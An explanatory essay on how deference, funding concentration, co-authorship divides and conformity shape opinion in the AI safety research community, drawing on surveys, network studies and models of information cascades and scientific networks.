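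## Deference within the AI safety community

The evaluators who inspect the labs' safety practices and many of the people who design them belong to a fairly small community of AI safety specialists. On questions such as when AI will match human abilities, these specialists have the same reasons as anyone else to copy a respected colleague or the majority. Someone who studies the inside of neural networks may know little about forecasting, and nobody can yet check a forecast of this kind. In general, though, specialists should be harder to sway than other machine learning researchers because they have spent years on the arguments.

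### Whom specialists follow

The most direct evidence comes from a small survey in October 2022. It asked users of two online forums, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, whom they deferred to on AI timelines, or forecasts of when very capable AI will arrive. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members rank AI among the greatest dangers to humanity. The 91 respondents most often named themselves or the forecaster Ajeya Cotra.

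The respondents named a wider range of people than the organiser had expected. But the organiser suspected that some of the less popular people named were deferring to the more popular ones, which would make the range of independent views narrower than it looked. One forum user wrote that even what felt like their own view had been largely shaped by the dates two well-known forecasters gave, although they would have given the forecasters' methods less weight on a first reading.

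The survey shows that some people in and around the field knowingly defer, but it can't show how common deference is. Anyone could take it, and people proud of their independent views had more reason to respond.

### A close community

Shazeda Ahmed, then at Princeton, and four colleagues studied how the community holds together in *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024). According to a talk announcement from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, they analysed four kinds of activity: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that people from effective altruism and related movements have merged into one "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They give the example of a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads the community's favourite books, takes a job at an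 AI company and spends her free time reading safety research on the forums.

Ahmed described the work in *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink. The team began in 2022 with the grants of the FTX Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company collapsed that November. They found a fairly small community with generous funding from a few philanthropies and technology billionaires. People posted research on forums without peer review, and others quickly built on it because the subject seemed so urgent.

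Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that some computer science professors took the fund's money without looking into its aims. She also kept meeting people wearing effective-altruist clothing who said they liked the community but did not agree with all its ideas. People who join for the company may adopt the community's opinions later, although these people had apparently belonged for some time without adopting all of them.

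The study shows how ideas could spread by deference, but not how often they do. Forum posts and prize rules record what people said, not whether they would have said it without a respected colleague's example. Ahmed also mentions interviews, but these may belong to a second project described in the Princeton announcement. The team did not compare AI safety with another specialty, such as particle physics, whose researchers presumably also share funders, conferences and friends. The paper appeared in a journal issue on AI and power, and one of the issue's editors told Hendrix that the contributors had reviewed each other's work, so the study also came out of a close-knit community.

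More recently, Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reported that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, had put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. (Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.) The article also reported that researchers, funders and lab staff in the San Francisco area often live together, date and share offices, and that even people who work on alignment for a living must earn the trust of existing members to join the AI Alignment Forum, a selective offshoot of LessWrong.

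There are good reasons for some of this. Until recently most academics dismissed alignment as a fringe subject, so its researchers had few outsiders to talk to. People who know each other can exchange results in days, while even a fast conference takes about three months.

Funders influence what people do. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* reports that 60% of respondents to one funder's 2023 survey listed, unprompted, a programme or organisation the funder supported among the four main influences on their careers. University groups came up most often, at 25%. But the survey was about careers, and a student may join a campus group because she is already worried about AI.

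### Safety and ethics researchers

Safety specialists rarely write papers with the researchers who might disagree with them most. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, compared work on AI safety (such as control and catastrophic risk) with work on AI ethics (such as fairness and accountability). They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then filtered them by keyword and with a language model, leaving 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

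They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. Of the collaborations involving a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher, and the corresponding figure for ethics was 68.2%. If people had chosen co-authors without regard to field, about half of all collaborations would have stayed within one field.

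The 83.1% figure may overstate the gap. About 51% of the researchers in the network had worked on both subjects, judging by the keywords in their papers. The three percentages fit together exactly if every collaboration counted was between two safety researchers, two ethics researchers, or one of each. The calculation therefore seems either to leave out the researchers who worked on both or to assign each of them to one side. Those researchers are the most likely to connect the two sides.

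A few authors provide most of the connections between AI safety and AI ethics research. Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher, and found that 88.1% of these chains passed through the best-connected 5% of authors, about 230 people. They see this as a sign that the exchange between the fields is fragile. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Nearly all the concentration therefore arises because a few people have a great many co-authors, which would be true however the field was divided.

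Researchers can write papers mostly within their own specialty without deferring to one another. Cardiologists, for example, seldom write papers with dermatologists. But because of this divide in co-authorship, a safety specialist will probably see more agreement about catastrophic risk among her co-authors than exists among everyone who studies the harms of AI.

### A disputed survey of leaders

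In February 2026, people about to attend the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting on risks to humanity's survival, answered a survey about AI. The organisers published the answers of the 59 who gave permission. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at 25% and expected AGI by 2033. Respondents agreed most clearly on how to spend money, with 43 of the 59 wanting more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example by setting up a permanent dictatorship.

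A critic on the forum where the results appeared objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they already agreed with a certain set of ideas. According to the critic, the organisers then gave the invitees memos to read by some of the most respected members of that circle, and several of the memos promoted work on AI-enabled takeovers. The organisers then polled the invitees and announced that leaders in AI safety agreed. The critic guessed that the invitees represented about 30% of thinking on the subject.

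The organisers accepted that the group was selected, and that the agenda and some of the popular memos stressed takeovers by people. But they said they recommended particular memos only at first, and soon ranked them by attendees' votes. Some of their original recommendations did poorly. They also thought many people had probably answered before reading the memos, though they lacked full data.

Ranking by votes doesn't remove social influence, because readers then see the majority's favourites first. But the two sides mainly disagree about timing. The organisers could check this if they know when each person answered and when each memo was posted. The test would be weak, because with about 30 people before and 30 after, a difference of 20 percentage points could still be due to chance.

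Selection would produce agreement on short timelines among AI safety leaders even if none of them had read a memo or copied each other, because people who think AGI is a century away seldom become leaders in the field. The middle half of their estimated dates for AGI ranged only from 2031 to 2036. Their estimates of the risk varied much more, with the middle half between 14% and 50% and the extremes at 5% and 95%. If they were strongly inclined to copy each other, this did not lead them to agree on the size of the risk, the question most central to their work.

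### How sensible people can copy a mistake

Economists showed in 1992 that a group can settle on a wrong answer even if every member reasons well, a process they called an information cascade. Suppose 101 researchers decide one after another whether to trust a new test for deception in AI models. Each has tried it privately, and each person's evidence points the right way 70% of the time. They can see what earlier researchers decided, but not why. If the test is useless but the first two researchers happen to get misleading results, the group can settle on trusting it.

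| Researcher | Own evidence | What earlier decisions reveal | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | For | Nothing | Trust |
| Second | For | One result for | Trust |
| Third | Against | Two results for | Trust |
| Fourth | Against | Two results for | Trust |

The third researcher weighs two results for the test against her own and concludes, correctly given what she knows, that it probably works. She would have trusted it whatever her own result was, so the fourth researcher learns nothing from her decision. He is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him. All 101 end up trusting the test because of two unlucky trials.

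The first two researchers are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. If they disagree, their results cancel out and the third starts afresh. About 16% of cascades (9 out of 58) are therefore wrong. If all 101 researchers had written down their own results before taking a majority vote, the majority would have been wrong less than once in 10,000 times.

Deference can still be the best choice for each person. A researcher who is right 70% of the time should follow an expert who is right 90% of the time. But if all 101 researchers in a group follow the same expert, the group is wrong 10% of the time, far more often than if they had each voted on their own evidence.

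These results assume that people see decisions without the reasons, that their evidence is independent and equally good, and that they choose in turn between two options. Safety specialists publish their reasons at great length, which should make cascades rarer. A date for AGI passed on in conversation without the reasons fits the model more closely. Cascades are also fragile, because so little evidence supports them. If a later researcher's evidence were right 90% of the time, it would outweigh the first two results, and she would reject the test. Others who knew how good her evidence was would then have reason to reconsider.

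### When less communication helps

In a cascade, people unintentionally hide their evidence, but the philosopher Kevin Zollman found in 2007 that a group can also go wrong when everyone shares all their evidence. In his simulations, scientists choose between a familiar method with a known success rate and a new one that may be better or worse. Each scientist uses the method they currently think is better, sees their own results and those of their contacts, and updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

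Suppose six researchers know that the old method of detecting deception works 50% of the time. They don't know whether the new method works 60% or 40% of the time, but the true figure is 60%. All six think the new method is probably better, with confidence ranging from 55% to 80%. The first to finish testing it succeeds in only three of ten tries. Each success multiplies the odds that the new method is better by 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5, so the odds fall by a factor of about five. Even the researcher who was 80% confident is now at 44%.

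If all six see this result, they go back to the old method. Nobody tries the new one again, so they never discover that the first researcher was unlucky. A result this bad turns up about 5% of the time. If the six form a ring and see only their neighbours' results, three give up and three carry on with the new method. Those three will probably do better, and their neighbours will see this and return to it.

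Zollman found that researchers connected in a ring identified the better method more often than researchers who were all connected to one another, but took longer. The ring's advantage depends on researchers abandoning whichever method looks worse. In later work, Zollman found that if researchers start with very firm opinions, some will keep using the method that looks worse, and full communication is then better. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor showed in 2017 that rings help mainly when the problem is hard, with few researchers, small experiments and methods of nearly equal quality.

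According to Transformer, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in working out the internal mechanisms of neural networks "misguided" and attributed it to the sentiments of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. If he is right, a more scattered community might have kept pursuing more alternatives. But the same article reports that Google DeepMind was pulling back from some of this work, so the whole field had not settled on one approach. A more scattered community may also take longer to agree, which is a serious drawback for people who expect AGI by 2033.

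### Knowing better and conforming anyway

In *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, James Weatherall and Cailin O'Connor extend Zollman's model so that the simulated scientists prefer to do what their contacts do, other things being equal. This is conformity in the everyday sense, not the strict one.

A simple model of conformity gives each method a score equal to its expected success rate plus 0.2 times the share of a researcher's contacts who use it. Suppose a researcher correctly believes that the new method works 60% of the time and the old one 50%. If four of her five contacts use the old method and one uses the new one, the old method scores 0.50 + 0.16 = 0.66 and the new one scores 0.60 + 0.04 = 0.64, so she uses the old method although she knows it is worse. If one more contact switched to the new method, it would score higher, at 0.68 to 0.62.

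Because she never uses the new method, her colleagues never see her succeed with it. Suppose her four colleagues all use the old method and her fifth contact belongs to another team, which uses the new one. She sees the other team's good results, but her colleagues don't, because people in the model see results only from their direct contacts. The two teams can therefore keep using different methods indefinitely.

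Weatherall and O'Connor found that communities can stay split, and that conformity generally made them worse at agreeing on the truth. If this applies to AI safety and ethics, adding a few more authors who work with both sides may not help much, because they could learn from one side and still follow the habits of the other.

The model depends on people caring about matching others' visible choices, and on nobody telling a colleague about a result they heard elsewhere. Real researchers share such results all the time. The model fits best where speaking up is risky, as when a junior researcher privately doubts the research agenda of the person who funds her.

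### Proposed remedies

The models suggest different remedies. People should share their own evidence before they hear what others think, to limit cascades. Some of them should keep testing unpopular ideas, so that the group doesn't agree too early. Dissenters should face smaller penalties, to reduce conformity.

The forum post *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* recommends that people who have no time to form their own view name the person they are relying on instead of just giving a date. In one of its sample answers, the speaker admits to having no view of their own and no idea whose to rely on.

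Deference can lead listeners to count one forecaster several times. Suppose five colleagues would each say 2040 on their own, but give half the weight to a famous forecaster who says 2030. They all report 2035. A newcomer who averages their answers and then gives half the weight to the same forecaster arrives at mid-2032. The forecaster has 75% of the weight in her estimate, though she thinks she has balanced one expert against five others.

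Another forum post, *Broad timelines*, says that its writer usually gives probabilities close to a personal view formed without deferring, specifically "to avoid deference cascades". The writer admits that this view is hard to separate from a deferential one, having formed it by talking to many people. A date from someone who has already absorbed the community's opinion may be less independent than it sounds.

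Experiments in other fields give some support to collecting opinions before people compare them. In 2011, Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students factual questions and let some of them revise their answers after seeing other people's. The answers moved closer together, but the group did not become more accurate. In 2017, however, Joshua Becker and colleagues found that groups became more accurate after exchanging estimates if all their members were equally connected. If one person was at the centre of the network, the group moved towards that person's estimate, whether or not it was accurate. Discussion may therefore do little harm to a group's forecast unless one forecaster has much more influence than the others.

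Anonymous polls reduce the pressure to agree in public. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, participants judged the lengths of lines after actors had unanimously given a wrong answer. When participants could write their answers privately, they went along with the group about two-thirds less often. A poll can also correct pluralistic ignorance if the organisers publish the results. But it cannot undo earlier influence, because a respondent who has already accepted a famous colleague's argument will give the same answer anonymously.

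Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a code of eight principles for documenting and checking safety claims, including one that calls for independent verification, and a scoring scheme for conferences, funders and labs. In a pilot of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that nine discussed their limitations seriously, but none cited an independent replication or outside check of its main claim. Navaie was the only scorer, and with so few papers, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28%.

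In a separate audit of eight papers, reviewers applied the code fairly consistently (a kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Nobody has yet shown that applying the code improves research. Navaie also recognises that researchers who adopt the code before their competitors may put themselves at a disadvantage.

The code covers research claims rather than deference, but it could still make deference safer. In Zollman's example, another careful test of the new method might have shown that the first researcher was unlucky. But a funder who already accepts or rejects a result, along with most of the community, may see little point in paying someone to replicate it.

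None of these remedies has had a proper trial among safety specialists. The organisers of the next summit could run such a trial by asking a random half of the attendees for their priorities before sending out any memos, and asking the other half afterwards. To reliably detect a rise in support from 60% to 80%, they would need about 160 people, nearly three times as many as the published results include.
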